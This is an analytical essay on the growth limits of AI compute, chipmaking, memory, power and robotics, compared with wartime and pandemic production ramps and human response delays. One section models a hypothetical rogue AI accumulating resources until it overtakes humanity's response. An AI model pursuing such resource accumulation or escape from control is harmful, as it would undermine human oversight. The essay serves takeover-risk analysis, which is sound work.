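Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips. In October 2026 it told investors that its total capacity had historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*). At 5% to 9% a year, capacity takes 8 to 14 years to double. Sales can grow much faster than capacity because TSMC earns more from its newest production methods. TSMC expects sales to rise 44% in 2026 (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*).

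TSMC is trying to expand faster than it ever has. It used to have four or five factory buildings under construction at a time and now has about 20 factories to build or equip, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. Its investment budget rose from about $40 billion in 2025 to between $60 billion and $64 billion in 2026. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, says a chip factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach mass production, so a factory begun with that money will reach mass production around the end of the decade.

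Wei was answering questions about Terafab, Elon Musk's plan to make chips for Tesla and SpaceX, and added that there were "no shortcuts". According to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026), Musk hopes to produce a test chip in May or June 2027 and begin volume production in the second half of 2028, but admits that the schedule is very uncertain. If construction started in 2026, meeting that schedule would beat Wei's three-year minimum.

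TSMC's second factory in Arizona still needed months of work after the building was finished. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 TSMC had completed construction and was installing equipment. Even after TSMC moved the date up, mass production was due to start in the third quarter of 2027, at least 37 weeks later.

TSMC reports that chipmaking equipment remains in short supply. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest features on advanced chips, and a single machine can weigh 165 tons. The shortage of packaging, the step that joins processors to memory, has also spread to the equipment and materials used for packaging, according to TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026).

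AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data quickly enough to keep the processor busy. Annual HBM sales nearly doubled from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, according to figures from the memory maker Micron cited by Epoch AI, but the increase reflects higher prices as well as higher output. All three major suppliers have effectively sold out, and the shortage is likely to last through 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

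TSMC has expanded its packaging capacity faster than it has expanded its chip factories. Packaging capacity rose from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025 (the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges). The doubling time lengthened from about nine months in 2024 to about thirteen in 2025.

### Data centres, electricity and robots

Data centres are built faster than chip factories. The largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee went from no working capacity at the end of February 2025 to about 280,000 H100-equivalents less than eight months later.

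The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for electrical power has doubled every ten. Computing power has grown faster because leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. Epoch AI expects the computing record to rise from 1.1 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 in July 2026 to 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion in January 2028, which would be a slower doubling of every ten months. Companies could still announce larger sites that open before then, but they would have to start building soon because build times are approaching two years.

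The world's AI chips at the start of 2026 would draw more than 10 gigawatts at full load, and cooling and other equipment would roughly double that. If the computing power sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year and chips become 40% more efficient each year, the electricity demand of each quarter's new chips doubles every 14 months. Power companies would struggle to expand total generation that fast, since Binder estimates that even an economy determined to grow would need about four years to double it. But AI has so far used only a small share of the world's energy, so it could take a larger one.

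Chip supply seems to be the tighter limit now. TSMC sent teams to check whether American power supplies and data-centre construction could keep up with its customers' plans, and concluded that demand for chips still exceeded supply. TSMC has an interest in reassuring investors about demand, but it also has good reason to check, because its factories would sit idle if customers couldn't switch on the chips.

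A company can grow faster than its industry by taking a larger share of the supply. OpenAI's data-centre capacity grew about threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, when it reached 1.9 gigawatts. The company expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year from 2025 to 2027.

By Forethought's figures, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, compared with two years for solar panels when demand was high. Manufacturers have built only about 100,000 humanoid robots, too few for the growth rate to have settled.

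| Input | Latest level | Recent doubling time | In weeks | Time to add capacity | What sets that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power | over 15 million H100-equivalents, early 2026 | 9 months (new chips sold) | 39 | 16 weeks in existing factories | Processing wafers, packaging, memory |
| TSMC's chip factories | nearly 20 projects, October 2026 | 8–14 years at the historical rate | 420–740 | 3–5 years | Cleanrooms, lithography and other equipment, ramp-up |
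| High-bandwidth memory | $35 billion of sales, 2025 | about 1 year, by value | 54 | shortage expected through 2027 | Cleanrooms and equipment |
| Largest AI data centre | 760,000 H100-equivalents, May 2026 | 7 months (computing power) | 30 | under 2 years | Construction, power and chip deliveries |
| Electricity for AI | about 20 gigawatts, early 2026 | 14 months (demand from new chips) | 62 | under 2 years at the largest sites | Generation, grid connections and permits |
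| All robots | – | 6 years | 313 | 24 weeks for a factory at the pace of Tesla's Shanghai plant | Construction and parts |
| Humanoid robots | about 100,000 built | no settled rate | – | the same | Construction and parts |
| Solar panels | – | 2 years when demand was high | 104 | – | – |

### How computing power outgrows its factories

Production of one product can grow partly through diversion, in which factories make less of another. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and of TSMC's packaging capacity. But Epoch AI estimates that they used only about 12% of the advanced processors. Phones and personal computers took most of the rest, so AI companies could get more processors by outbidding phone makers. Other buyers had little memory or packaging to give up, so the supply of AI chips depended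 mainly on how fast manufacturers could expand those two.

Governments can also redirect supply. In December 2024 Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of HBM, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers. New American export controls then effectively closed that market, which made more memory available to the four American designers without any new factory. Epoch AI reports that by the second half of 2025 these designers were using nearly all the world's HBM.

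By 2026 AI had used up much of the spare room in processor production as well. The main AI chips were moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which had mostly been used for phone and computer chips. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that AI will use just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These shares include the ordinary processors and networking chips that go into AI servers, so they aren't directly comparable with the 12%.

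If 3-nanometre output stayed at its 2026 level and AI's demand for wafers grew only as fast as the estimated number of AI chips, 1.56-fold a year, AI would need all of that output after about 14 months. If demand grew 2.5-fold a year, this would take less than seven months. New factories will extend that time. TSMC plans to open one 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan in the first half of 2027 and another in the first half of 2028, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). Diverting output to AI can therefore probably sustain present growth for about a year or two, but only because TSMC began work on the next factories before AI had taken over the existing ones.

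Even a drastic switch from making phone chips to making AI chips wouldn't add much. Chiam and colleagues calculate that if TSMC gave AI a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers meant for smartphones in 2026, it could make about 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7 chips. That equals about 3.5 million H100-equivalents, or 23% of the world's stock at the start of the year. Using all of the smartphone wafers would not quite double that stock, and the extra chips would still need packaging and memory.

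Memory makers have even less to divert. If consumers bought 25% fewer devices, they would free memory equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand, measured in bits. But HBM needs three to four times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, so converting the freed production lines would raise HBM supply by only 20% to 27%. Halving device sales would raise it by 40% to 53%. Chiam and colleagues consider a 10% to 15% fall in sales much more likely, and think memory makers have already planned for it.

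Manufacturers can also run existing equipment harder. Chiam and colleagues expect TSMC's 3-nanometre lines to exceed their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. TSMC is moving some production steps to other factories and converting equipment from its older 5-nanometre process, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. Packaging is easier to expand because outside firms can do some of it, and Intel offers an alternative method.

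Higher prices change who gets the existing supply long before they increase it. The four designers' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and lithography machines. But ordinary memory has also risen so much in price that manufacturers can earn as much from it as from HBM, so AI companies may have to pay more to persuade them to switch to HBM.

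The money available for investment is also limited. Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking had reached 1.4% of American output by the first quarter of 2026. After a little over six doublings, it would equal the country's entire output.

### What a one-week doubling would demand

If the world's AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, it grows by about 1.8% a week. To double it in one week, manufacturers would have to deliver about 56 times as much as they do now. AI accounted for 12% of advanced processors in 2025, so switching all production of these processors to AI would raise AI output only about eightfold. At that rate, even with unlimited memory and packaging, the first doubling would take nearly seven weeks. The second would take almost fourteen, because the same weekly output would have to add twice as much computing power.

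Those chips would also arrive late. Factories start work on an AI processor about 16 weeks before it ships, and package it about 8 weeks before. If shipments doubled every week, shipments in 16 weeks would be 65,536 times as large as this week's, and factories would have to start making those chips now. They would need an enormous amount of idle space at the start.

New factories would take far too long to build. Weekly doubling leaves at most a few weeks, but Wei's three to five years is 156 to 260 weeks. To open a chip factory in four weeks, builders would have to work 39 to 65 times as fast as TSMC.

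Diverting supply from other uses could take other inputs further. AI uses 20 gigawatts, about one nine-hundredth of the 18 terawatts of power that people use, including fuel for heating and transport, so AI could double its use almost ten times before it needed all of that power. The world builds roughly 90 million vehicles a year, and at 1.5 tonnes each, one week's production weighs as much as 26 million humanoid robots of 100 kilograms. If every vehicle factory could switch to humanoids overnight, the present 100,000 robots could double weekly for about eight weeks. After that, each doubling would need more robots in a week than the factories could make. In practice the limit would come much sooner, because robots need precise joints, hands and computer chips that car factories don't produce.

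Some of these delays are physical. A manufacturer has to finish a cleanroom before installing equipment, and a wafer has to go through its processing steps in order. People might shorten the steps, but extra workers can't start the last step before the first is complete.

Commercial decisions cause other delays. Chiam and colleagues note that the AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's investment did not exceed its previous peak until 2025. A manufacturer that expands too early could be left with an idle factory, and memory makers have similar reasons for caution. TSMC and Terafab have discussed sharing capacity, but Wei insists that TSMC run any shared factory, and Musk wants Terafab to operate independently. Chinese export restrictions create a legal risk further up the supply chain. TSMC has started looking for equipment that uses fewer rare-earth parts, according to a Reuters story cited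 by Observer.

Public authorities also work to fixed timetables, and better technology doesn't automatically change them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of America's drug regulator, which must publish notice of an advisory meeting at least 15 days in advance. The rule reportedly helped delay Covid vaccines. If a data-centre regulator had the same rule, an industry that doubled weekly would more than quadruple between the notice and the meeting. A government could shorten the notice period, but would have to do so before the industry started growing that fast.

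Abundant AI labour would probably help most with design, planning, permit applications and finding faults on a new production line. If much of the one to two years of ramp-up is spent finding faults, AI might shorten it considerably. Robots could also build around the clock. Concrete would still take just as long to harden, though engineers might choose materials or designs that avoid the wait.

Production records can't show how much time all this would save. They describe what people built with human labour, at present prices, for customers whose future demand was uncertain. TSMC's slow historical growth partly reflects how much capacity it thought it could sell, so it doesn't measure the fastest possible growth. The record for AI chips can overstate how fast production can expand, because their output grew quickly by using factories that already existed for other products.

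Still, automation would have to speed up factory construction enormously to keep pace with demand that doubled every week. Suppose it let TSMC build a chip factory in 168 days, as quickly as Tesla built its Shanghai car plant, and start at full output. Demand would grow almost 17 million-fold before the factory opened.

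## How fast economies have moved resources in past emergencies

Chip makers expand cautiously because they don't know how much they will sell. In a war or a pandemic, a government can promise to buy everything a factory makes and order other factories to switch to the same product. These emergencies are therefore better evidence of the response growth rate, which is how fast people can expand the resources they put into a response once they act.

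The calculation is the same in each case. If output rises from Q₁ to Q₂ in a time t, its average doubling time is

t / log2(Q₂/Q₁)

An average can hide a fast start and a slow finish. It also leaves out the wait for the first extra output.

### American aircraft

On 16 May 1940, President Franklin Roosevelt called for the United States to build 50,000 aircraft a year. Factories delivered 450 military aircraft that month. According to *Aircraft and Equipment*, a statistical record of the US Army Air Forces, monthly deliveries rose from 255 in January 1940 to a peak of 9,086 in March 1944. Output therefore grew 36-fold in 50 months, doubling every 9.7 months on average. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Aviation Facts and Figures 1945* (1945) puts production in January 1939 at 143 military aircraft, and counting from then gives an average doubling time of just over 10 months.

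Existing factories responded first. By December 1940 they were delivering 838 aircraft a month, nearly twice as many as in May, though some of these filled earlier orders. Output reached the rate Roosevelt had asked for, about 4,170 a month, in August 1942, 27 months after his request.

Growth in aircraft output then slowed, but much less by weight than by number, because factories were switching from trainers to heavy bombers. The number of aircraft doubled in six months during 1940, but at the pace of 1942 and 1943 doubling would have taken 15 or 16 months. *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (Levenson 1944) gives monthly deliveries of 3.4 million pounds in January 1941, including spare parts, and 102 million in May 1944, which means that output by weight doubled every 8.2 months on average. The doubling time was 5.6 months in 1941 and about nine in each of the next two years.

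Growth in the workforce accounted for a little over half of those doublings. The number of workers, including subcontractors, grew 6.6-fold between the two dates, and the weight delivered per worker grew 4.6-fold. Longer working hours contributed very little. The average week in the main aircraft plants was 44.7 hours in January 1941, 48.9 a year later and 46.8 in May 1944.

A factory can raise output more by adding night and weekend shifts than by lengthening each worker's week, but it can do so only once. Going from one shift working 40 hours a week to running all 168 hours multiplies output by at most 4.2, or about two doublings.

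The plant-by-plant figures in *Aircraft and Equipment* can be used to roughly separate old factories from new ones. Plants that had delivered at least one military aircraft in 1940 built about 52,000 of the 95,000 delivered in 1944. Their combined output rose almost ninefold from 1940 to 1944, partly because their owners enlarged them. Plants that had delivered none in 1940 built the other 43,000 or so, about 45% of the total.

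New plants took a long time to become useful. Ford's bomber factory at Willow Run in Michigan delivered 24 aircraft in 1942, 1,291 in 1943 and 3,991 in 1944. Output from converted plants grew in a similar way. Eastern Aircraft, a General Motors division that took over car factories in New Jersey, delivered 26 aircraft in 1942, 2,546 in 1943 and 6,611 in 1944. Conversion contributed more to component production. When employment in engine plants peaked, car companies managed half the workers, and Levenson estimates that subcontractors did a third of engine production and a fifth of airframe production.

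Money soon stopped being the main constraint. In the year after July 1940, Congress appropriated $12 billion for defence, about ten times what the country had spent annually in the 1930s. Manufacturers still had to obtain machine tools and train workers, and some items took as long as two years to produce.

The government could ease labour shortages more easily than other constraints. In 1942 the armed forces took 17% of the workers from the main aircraft, engine and propeller plants. West Coast manufacturers warned that they could not supply both aeroplanes and soldiers, and in November 1943 the government stopped drafting their workers. The plants also hired women, whose share of the workforce rose from 5% in January 1942 to 37% in late 1943. Both measures had a limit, because workers in these factories were unavailable to the army or other industries.

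Shortages also led managers to use what they had more effectively. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2024) found that plants met surging demand by improving production methods, outsourcing and reducing absenteeism, mainly where capacity was tight. In slides for an earlier version, Ilzetzki (2021) estimated that productivity rose 0.2% for each 1% increase in demand. If that relationship held for large changes, doubling demand would raise productivity by about 15%, and the rest of the extra output would have to come from more people and equipment.

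All this growth came from copying known designs. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, an official history, every aircraft the service fought with was in production or development before the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. New weapons rarely took less than three years to go from conception to use. If a response had needed a new kind of machine, the nine-month doublings would have begun only after that delay.

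### Merchant ships in two world wars

Shipbuilding grew even faster. The U.S. Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress for the Period Ended June 30 1945* (1946) gives deliveries in deadweight tons, the weight a ship can carry. They rose 30-fold, from 638,000 tons in 1940 to 19.3 million in 1943, which is a doubling every 7.3 months. Between 1941 and 1942 they rose sevenfold, a doubling every 4.3 months.

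Most of the increase came from the Liberty ship, a slow cargo vessel with a standard design. The government announced the first 200 in January 1941, and shipyards delivered the first two at the end of December. In 1936 the country had 10 yards able to build ocean-going ships, with 46 shipways (the berths where ships are assembled). By June 1943 it had 81 yards of all kinds and more than 300 shipways, according to the U.S. Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress for the Period Ended June 30 1943* (1944). During the programme, the time to build a Liberty ship fell from 244 days for the first to an average of just over 50. With 6.5 times as many shipways, each turning out ships 4.9 times as fast, output would rise about 32-fold. That is close to the actual increase, although many shipways built other vessels.

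Most of the increase in shipbuilding speed came from prefabrication and welding. Yards assembled large sections of each ship elsewhere on the site, so the ship spent less time on the shipway. They also worked 24 hours a day, seven days a week.

*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997) follows Calship in Los Angeles, one of the largest new yards. Builders started on the yard in January 1941, and it delivered its first ship 59 weeks later. That ship took 1.73 million hours of labour, and the quickest, in June 1943, took 406,000.

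Economists had long treated this improvement as a classic case of learning by doing, in which workers and managers become more productive through practice. Thompson found that the yard had also been getting more equipment. The first two rounds of spending, for the shipways and basic facilities, made up only a third of what the Maritime Commission eventually authorised at Calship. The rest went mostly on cranes, welding gear and prefabrication buildings. After he accounted for equipment, heavier use of the yard and lower quality, learning explained almost none of the improvement. The published version, Thompson (2001), is more cautious and concludes that estimates of learning are sensitive to the data on equipment. Whether the gains came from practice or equipment matters for a response to a fast takeoff, because workers gain experience on the job, but equipment has to be made before they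 can use it.

Faster production lowered the quality of the ships. Of the 306 standard Liberty ships that Calship built, 63 eventually cracked, 19 of them seriously enough to endanger the ship. Thompson estimates that for ships begun before May 1943, cutting direct labour per ship from 1.25 million hours to 350,000 raised the probability of a fracture from almost zero to about a third. Design changes that spring reduced the probability at the higher speed to about a tenth.

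More money would not have removed every shortage. Faster ships needed turbines, and there were too few turbine factories until the beginning of 1944, so the Maritime Commission relied on the slower Liberty ship. Steel was also scarce, and a new yard would have competed with existing ones for it. The commission cancelled a large yard planned by the boatbuilder Andrew Higgins, and when he blamed rival shipbuilders, it produced evidence of the steel shortage, according to the history blog Naval Gazing (2021).

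American shipbuilding in the First World War, a generation earlier, is a useful check. Shipbuilding History's *Deliveries From U.S. Shipyards* (2010) shows output rising from 488,000 tons in 1916 to 5.7 million in 1920, doubling about every 13.5 months. But the fighting ended in November 1918, and 78% of the tonnage delivered from 1917 to 1920 arrived in 1919 and 1920, too late for the war.

### Masks, vaccines and shells

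The fastest case is Chinese face mask production at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. China's planning commission reported that daily output reached 116 million on 29 February 2020, 12 times the figure for 1 February. That is 3.6 doublings in 28 days, or about one every eight days.

Much of this was idle equipment starting up again. At the beginning of February, with factories closed for the New Year holiday, mask output was about half of capacity. Capacity itself rose 5.2-fold during the month, doubling about every 12 days, as manufacturers added production lines and companies from other industries, including the carmaker BYD, joined in. Masks are cheap and simple, and the machines that make them are small. Filter fabric was harder because the equipment for it took months to build and install. Mask makers could not have continued at that pace for long in any case, since six more doublings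 would have provided a new mask every day for nearly everyone on Earth.

Testing caused most of the delay in producing Covid-19 vaccines. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine's sequence within days. Moderna and the partners Pfizer and BioNTech began their large trials on 27 July. Pfizer and BioNTech announced their results on 9 November, and Britain authorised their vaccine on 2 December, about 47 weeks after the genome was published. A process that doubled monthly would have grown about 1,700-fold in that time.

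Production then expanded quickly. Pfizer and BioNTech aimed to make about 50 million doses in 2020 and made about 3 billion in 2021. Those figures imply a doubling time of two months, but this overstates the pace because production was only getting started in 2020. The companies relied mainly on existing plants. BioNTech bought one in Marburg, Germany, in September 2020 and was making vaccine there early the next year.

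Governments shortened this process considerably by ordering doses and paying for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. A vaccine trial normally has to wait for enough volunteers to catch the disease, so regulators might have shortened the process further by allowing researchers to infect volunteers deliberately. This would have put the volunteers at some risk, and researchers would still have needed to watch for side effects.

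Artillery shell production shows how slowly output can grow when governments want more of a familiar product but remain at peace. The United States made about 14,000 standard 155-millimetre shells a month when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Output took about a year to rise noticeably and 20 months to double. By September 2024 it had reached about 40,000 a month, still doubling about every 20 months. The army missed its target of making 100,000 a month by October 2025.

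The early gains came from extra shifts and new equipment at old plants, while a new factory in Texas took longer to contribute. Explosives were also scarce. American factories had stopped making TNT in the 1980s, and a plant the army ordered in 2024 was not due to open until 2028.

European Union officials estimated that the bloc's production capacity rose from about 300,000 shells a year before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine to a million by January 2024, which would be a doubling every 13 months. In March 2023, EU governments promised Ukraine a million shells within a year, but they had supplied only about half by the deadline. Manufacturers wanted long-term contracts before they built new lines, so earlier orders would probably have brought more shells sooner, although explosives would still have taken time to produce.

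### China and the growth of whole economies

The LessWrong exchange used China's industrial growth, which had a five-year doubling time, as its benchmark for how fast people can build. For growth of 30% a year, the commenter gave a doubling time of 2.4 years instead of the exact 2.6, perhaps by using the rule of 72, which divides 72 by the percentage growth rate. The rule works well for savings accounts but badly for explosive growth; at 100% a year, it gives about nine months instead of a year.

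No single decision started China's boom, so there is no delay between decision and first output to measure, but steel production gives an idea of the pace. Chinese mills made about 128 million tonnes of crude steel in 2000 and 489 million in 2007, which is 1.9 doublings in seven years, or one every 3.6 years. Almost all of the increase came from new plants. As the commenter pointed out, China also had advantages it could use only once, such as a large population ready to move into industry and rivers it had not yet dammed. Industrial growth has since slowed a great deal, to 5.8% in 2024, which is a doubling every 12 years.

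Wartime aircraft production doubled in about a sixth of the five years in the exchange, but it was a single industry drawing on all the others. Aircraft employment, including suppliers, rose from under 100,000 in January 1940 to 2.1 million in late 1943, about 4% of the country's civilian workers. Fewer than five more doublings of that workforce would have required every civilian worker.

The American economy as a whole grew far more slowly. Output rose between 17% and 19% a year after inflation from 1941 to 1943, according to the government's national accounts, a rate that would double it in about 4.2 years. Incentives were strong, the government had broad powers, and the economy had a lot of slack, with nearly 15% of the workforce unemployed in 1940. The commenter's assumption that people would double their resources every four years is therefore about right for a whole economy at full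 effort, but too pessimistic for a single product that everyone agrees to put first.

### Which takeoff speeds a response could match

The recorded cases range from eight days to several years.

| Case | Before | Later | Average doubling time | Wait for first extra output | Doubling it could match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese masks | 9.7 million a day, 1 February 2020 | 116 million, 29 February 2020 | 8 days | days | monthly, while it lasted |
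| Pfizer and BioNTech vaccine | about 50 million doses, 2020 | about 3 billion, 2021 | 2 months | 47 weeks, mostly testing | yearly |
| US merchant ships, Second World War | 638,000 tons, 1940 | 19.3 million tons, 1943 | 7.3 months | almost a year for Liberty ships | yearly |
| US military aircraft, by weight | 3.4 million pounds a month, January 1941 | 102 million, May 1944 | 8.2 months | months in existing plants | yearly |
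| US merchant ships, First World War | 488,000 tons, 1916 | 5.7 million tons, 1920 | 13.5 months | – | none of the three |
| US artillery shells | 14,000 a month, February 2022 | 40,000, September 2024 | 20 months | about a year | none of the three |
| Chinese steel | 128 million tonnes, 2000 | 489 million tonnes, 2007 | 3.6 years | no single decision | none of the three |

(The last column compares each case with doubling every week, month and year.)

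If a rogue AI starts with a hundredth of people's resources and doubles them every year, a response that grows as fast as American wartime shipbuilding would increase people's lead. If the response grew only as fast as recent American shell production, the AI would need about 16 years to catch up. At 15% growth a year, it would need more than eight.

Wartime shipbuilding grew too slowly to keep up with an AI that doubles every month. The AI catches up after 7.7 months if people expand their resources at the shipbuilding rate, compared with 6.8 months if they double them only every four years. The United States also needed almost a year from the decision to build Liberty ships to get the first ones, so an AI that doubled monthly would have taken the lead before they were ready. That year doesn't include the time it took to recognise the danger.

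If the AI doubles every week, an economy growing at the wartime rate would be overtaken little more than a day later than one that doubles every four years. Only mask production came close to doubling weekly, and it did so for four weeks, when partly idle factories made a product that needed no new design.

These cases probably overstate what a typical response would achieve, because successes are better recorded than failures. Historians and statisticians have documented the Liberty ship in detail but have mostly forgotten Higgins's yard. Nearly all the cases also began from small bases, which makes early growth look dramatic. Willow Run's output grew 54-fold between 1942 and 1943, but only because production had barely started in 1942.

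With the labour and tools of 1941, people took 59 weeks to build the Calship shipyard and deliver a ship from it. AI might help people build faster, so these past cases may understate how fast they could respond. But to match a monthly doubling from the start, they would need the extra factories to be ready within weeks or already built.

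## How long people take to notice and decide

Wartime production records begin when a government places an order. Before that, somebody has to notice that something unusual is happening, attribute it to a cause and decide what to do. Carrying out the decision takes more time. These four steps make up the response delay, the time from the start of a dangerous process to the first human action that affects it. The harm from a delay depends on how many times the danger doubles before the delay ends.

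No AI takeoff has happened yet, so the best evidence on how long people take to notice and decide comes from other fast-growing dangers and from smaller AI incidents.

### Epidemics that doubled within days

Before European governments intervened in early 2020, confirmed cases of Covid-19 doubled about every three days. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, found that distancing measures typically took at least nine days to show up in the figures, because people who had already caught the virus still had to fall ill and get tested. Nine days is three doublings at that rate, so a government that acted at 1,000 confirmed cases could see 8,000 before it knew whether its measures were working.

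According to *Joint Analysis of the Epidemic Evolution and Human Mobility*, a study of Spain's first COVID-19 wave, delaying the whole response by one doubling time doubles infections, hospital admissions and deaths if the virus spreads at a constant rate until people respond.

*Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* fits a model of transmission in care homes and the wider community to surveillance data from each region of England. The model estimates 48,600 deaths in the first wave, up to 1 July 2020. It estimates 25,600 deaths (95% credible interval 15,900 to 38,400) if the lockdown had begun a week earlier, and 132,800 (91,900 to 180,700) if it had begun a week later. The earlier lockdown lowers the death toll by 0.9 doublings, and the later one raises it by 1.4. The comparison assumes that people would have obeyed an earlier lockdown as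 well as they obeyed the real one. An earlier lockdown might also have led to a larger second wave, unless the government had brought forward its autumn measures.

A second estimate for England is higher. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* simulates the growth of confirmed cases between 3 March and 1 June. Acting one week earlier reduces cases by 74% and deaths by about 34,000, and two weeks earlier reduces cases by 93%. Both percentages correspond to a doubling time of about 3.6 days. The estimate is higher partly because this study shifts both voluntary distancing and the lockdown earlier, while the first shifts only the lockdown. Acting a week earlier would also have let the country leave full lockdown after 35 days instead of 69.

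*Excess Deaths and Hospital Admissions for COVID-19 Due to a Late Implementation* estimates that a lockdown one week earlier in Italy would have prevented 44% of deaths (95% confidence interval 38% to 50%). Such figures can't be checked by experiment, but three different methods give estimates of roughly 0.8 to 1.9 doublings for a week's delay.

Acting on old data can do as much harm as hesitating. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* models an outbreak that starts with 100 exposed people, in which a fixed rule tightens or loosens restrictions according to the latest case counts. The outbreak causes 80% fewer cases when the counts come from rapid public testing and are 2 days old than when they come from hospitals and are 14 days old. Restrictions are also slightly lighter on average with the newer data. Adjusting the rule can't fully make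 up for the older data.

Covid-19 cases doubled about every three days, and governments still brought the first wave under control. Lockdown orders applied to everybody at once and reduced the growth rate, so the response didn't have to grow as fast as the virus. A one-week doubling time therefore doesn't put a process beyond human control if people have a similar measure, such as switching off the computers it runs on, and use it early.

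### A worm that doubled within seconds

The Slammer worm, a program that copied itself across the internet, began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes.

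The Slammer worm infected about 75,000 machines. Growing from one machine to 75,000 takes just over 16 doublings, or 2 minutes and 18 seconds at the worm's initial speed. At that speed, an engineer who noticed the worm after one minute and took another minute to telephone a colleague would have finished the call when it was nearly 18,000 times its original size. The worm took longer in practice, partly because uninfected machines became harder to find. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) reports that "human response was ineffective". Engineers could still block the worm's traffic afterwards, but by then few vulnerable machines were left to protect.

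The Code Red worm of 2001 doubled every 37 minutes, so an engineer who needed an hour to act would have let it triple. With a one-week doubling time, the same hour would allow growth of about 0.4%.

| Process | Doubling time | Delay | Doublings | Growth during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 in Europe | 3 days | 9 days before measures showed an effect | 3 | 8-fold |
| Covid-19 in England, second estimate | 3.6 days | 1 week | 1.9 | 3.8-fold |
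| Code Red | 37 minutes | 1 hour | 1.6 | 3.1-fold |
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | 1 minute | 7.1 | 133-fold |

After Slammer, people called for systems that would recognise an attack and stop it automatically. The columnist Scott Bradner (2003) was cautious, pointing out that Staniford, Paxson and Weaver had already shown how hard it would be to react fast enough. Their earlier paper had described a hypothetical worm that could attack most vulnerable machines in well under an hour, and Slammer was faster than they had imagined. The reliable protection was a patch that Microsoft had published six months before Slammer, and anyone who had installed it didn't need to react.

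### Why exponential growth takes people by surprise

Even people who have noticed a danger may put off acting because it still looks small. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the plan for a review of the research, quotes Stango and Zinman's definition of exponential growth bias as a "pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions" when judging them by intuition. Suppose a quantity goes from 1 to 2 in a week. Someone who expects it to add 1 every week will predict 11 after ten weeks, but if it keeps doubling it will reach 1,024.

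In classic experiments published in 1975, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people numbers or graphs that grew exponentially, such as a rising pollution index, and asked them to extend the series by intuition. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. The error got worse as growth got steeper, and neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience of growing quantities improved the answers.

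Experiments during the pandemic found the same error but gave more reason to think it can be corrected. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, found that people thought of the virus as spreading linearly, and that those whose mistake the researchers corrected were significantly more willing to support distancing. Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated an American online experiment from March 2020 with German students that November. They chose a group they thought unlikely to show the bias, but it was about as strong as among the Americans. One simple educational exercise reduced the bias, and students who received the exercise approved more of contact restrictions.

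How people hear about growth also matters. Suppose a country has 1,000 cases and the number rises 26% a day. After 30 days it will have about a million. If restrictions slow the growth to 9% a day, it will have about 13,000. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* reports an experiment in which people judged the benefit of slowing an epidemic. When they heard growth rates and had to estimate how many cases the measures would prevent, most drastically underestimated the number. They did better when they heard doubling times. Asking how much time the measures would gain worked better still, and the median answer was then correct. (In the example, the country would reach a million cases about 50 days later.)

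People who knew about the bias still showed it. Among people asked to estimate case numbers, 83% of those given growth rates and 91% of those given doubling times expected others to guess too low, but still guessed too low themselves.

These results concern quick intuitive judgments, mostly by people with no special training. An AI company or a ministry can use a spreadsheet, which has no such bias. But they need a growth rate to put in it, and early in a new kind of emergency they may have only one or two incidents to estimate it from. People then judge by how serious the latest incident looks. A warning that a week's delay would double the danger would probably be more useful to them than a percentage growth rate.

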